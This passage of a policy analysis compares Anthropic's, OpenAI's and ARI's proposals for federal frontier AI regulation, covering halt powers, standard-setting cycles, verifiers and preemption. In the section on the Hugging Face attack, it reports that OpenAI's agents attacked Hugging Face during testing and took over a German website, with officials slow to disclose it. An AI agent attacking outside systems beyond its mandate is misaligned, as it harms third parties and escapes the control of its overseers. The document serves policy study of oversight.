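| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Other federal bodies | No restriction proposed | Barred from suspending a model |

The word "imminent" may matter most. If an evaluator concluded that the pathogen model would probably help someone attempt a deadly attack within five years, that could be a significant risk under the framework, but a judge might not call it imminent. A developer that gave its evaluator only two days with a model might face a penalty under the draft, but the published accounts don't list poor access as a ground for stopping the release.

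Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. This doesn't prove that the threshold is too high, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a disaster far larger than any so far was close.

The draft would prevent any other agency or official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic had reason to want this, because the export directive had forced it to suspend its best models. Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, a single route would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But if the Commerce Department refused to act, nobody else in the federal government could. Whether the clause would stop another export order like the one in June depends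 on the bill's exact wording.

The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic said that Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. The draft seems not to meet that condition, at least on the power to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

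### ARI's rising minimum

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no enacted law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. It also claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments over the previous two years.

ARI's blueprint covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework on five risks:

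- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research;
- large-scale manipulation;
- models acting outside human control.

The framework must explain the developer's tests, the results that trigger safeguards and the conditions for stopping development or release. The duties also apply to models a developer uses only internally.

A federal regulator then sets minimum standards for the frameworks and revises them in regular cycles. It draws on the companies' published practices, CAISI's analysis, independent research and the findings of federal examiners. Here is how one cycle might work for the pathogen trial, with invented numbers:

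1. Five developers file frameworks with limits of 25, 20, 20, 15 and 10 percentage points on how far a model may raise novices' success. The developer with the 10-point limit also uses a filter that blocks detailed questions about growing dangerous viruses.
2. Examiners find that the filter cuts one model's gain from 20 points to 6 and wrongly blocks only 2% of ordinary biology questions. CAISI gets similar results with another company's model.
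3. The regulator decides that no framework may set a limit above 12 points. It doesn't have to use the companies' average, which is 18. It prescribes a trial with 1,000 volunteers, because chance could move the result of the earlier 100-person trial by about 15 points in either direction.
4. Four developers have to lower their limits. Examiners first check that the new frameworks meet the standard, then that the developers follow them. A model with a 20-point gain now needs better safeguards before release.
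5. In the next cycle, a developer shows that it can keep the gain below 4 points at little cost. The regulator lowers the maximum to 8 points for everyone, and it can't later return to 12.

None of these steps would require Congress to pass a new law, so the blueprint uses disclosure to inform standards without depending on a later majority. It is less clear what minimum would apply before the first cycle produces one.

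The rule against lowering standards would stop developers from relaxing a limit whenever it became inconvenient, but it could also make mistakes hard to correct. If researchers found that the pathogen trial used an unrealistically easy task and replaced it with a better one, someone would have to judge which limit in the new trial was as safe as 8 points in the old one, and a company or campaign group could challenge that judgment. ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements if advances in safety make this possible, but never in a way that reduces the public's margin of safety.

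Developers would also know that any practice they published could become compulsory. A company with a cheap, effective filter might welcome that, because its rivals would have to catch up. Another might keep an expensive experiment out of its framework for fear of having to continue it. Giving federal examiners access would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

### Who checks developers under ARI's plan

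ARI would have the government carry out every examination itself at first, so that enforcement doesn't have to wait for a private auditing industry. Government specialists would test models, and a standing team would inspect each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

In the second phase, each developer would also hire an accredited private verifier for each risk. In the third, one private verifier chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government would do most of the compliance work. Work would move to private verifiers only in fields where the regulator certified that there were enough of them. The government would always do some of the examinations itself and decide whether a framework was adequate. Verifiers would be paid from a fund that developers paid into and the regulator ran, and there would be a limit on the share of its income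 a verifier could earn from one developer.

ARI's plan addresses Khan's point about the lack of auditors better than either company's plan, but the government would have to hire most of the experts immediately. Khan thinks their pay would limit the government more than the cost of computing, because developers compete for the same people. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers but doesn't estimate the cost.

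For dangers that the standards miss, ARI's proposal would let named senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in use. An order would expire after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a limited period while the court decided. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order before the government could stop anything. ARI's approach is faster, which matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, but a mistaken order could stop a harmless model for three days before any court considered it.

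ARI also says that when the regulator and developer disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, further development or release should stop until they resolve the dispute. This would make a slow regulator expensive for companies. OpenAI would instead let a developer release its model even if the evaluation is unfinished, which would be dangerous for the public if the regulator is slow.

The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If the first standards took two years and each revision another two, the regulator could revise them three times before then. A deadlocked Congress might not renew the law, but state laws would provide some protection. Equivalent state duties would remain in force, though developers could satisfy them by complying with the federal law. If the federal law expired, developers would have to comply with the state laws directly. This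 arrangement would also largely prevent the gap that OpenAI's proposed preemption could create.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's September call

On 9 September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning in December. OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* describes this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

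The attack can't be the only reason for the change, because the June blueprint had already proposed compulsory audits and evaluations. In September OpenAI gave other reasons, saying that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and citing a recent jump in capabilities when it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously opposed. But it was also under pressure over its agents. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the company about the attack, accusing it of redacting important details and recklessly continuing its tests, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

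In one shift since June, OpenAI promised to keep supporting state AI legislation until Congress acted, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It is less clear whether OpenAI wants a failed test to block a model's release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company asked for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which could mean tests that a model must pass before release, or tests that only have to be run before then.

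The attack showed a gap in the June blueprint, which would require a CAISI evaluation before public release and reports of incidents "involving deployed models." OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so under that wording the company might have had no duty to report it. The Business Times also reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website that spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Lawmakers who want evidence from near misses therefore need a reporting duty that covers tests and internal use. ARI's blueprint comes closest because it covers internal use and requires prompt reports of safety incidents, but Congress would still have to define "safety incident."

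### Whether developers favour rules they can already meet

When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. In September, critics close to the White House said developers wanted rules that would raise smaller competitors' costs. OpenAI replied that the rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models.

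That is a good answer for most small firms, but less so for one about to become large. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier. The size of the burden depends on the threshold, which OpenAI's blueprint does not specify. If outside checks cost $10 million a year, they would add at most 1% to the budget of a company covered by Anthropic's framework because it spent over $1 billion on research. For a company just above ARI's $100 million threshold, they would equal about 10% of training costs.

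Another complaint is that the proposed duties would change little because the leading developers already perform them. This partly conflicts with the first complaint, since a duty that costs almost nothing can't do much to keep rivals out. It applies best to the transparency proposals of 2025. That year, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. But he argued that companies might have less reason to stay open as their models became more powerful, so the law should require them to continue. His point is fair, given that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its energy use.

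Anthropic's 2026 framework is harder to dismiss in this way, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models. In February the company also gave $20 million to Public First, a group supporting candidates who favour AI safety rules. A rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter regulation (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). A donation can serve a company's interests as well as its principles, but it is difficult to see why a company that only wanted light rules would fund Public First.

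The draft bill Anthropic based on its framework gives critics better evidence. It would set a high threshold for blocking a model, bar other agencies from acting and remove some state rules. Each choice has a reasonable defence, but all three favour developers. Anthropic called the policies "sensible" and consistent with its framework, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

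Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Anthropic's framework would have a regulator set the maximum gain allowed in a pathogen trial, and that omission matters more than the companies' motives. A developer could set its own limit at 25 points, and outside checks would follow. Under ARI's plan, the regulator could require a limit of 12, even if most developers had chosen a higher one.
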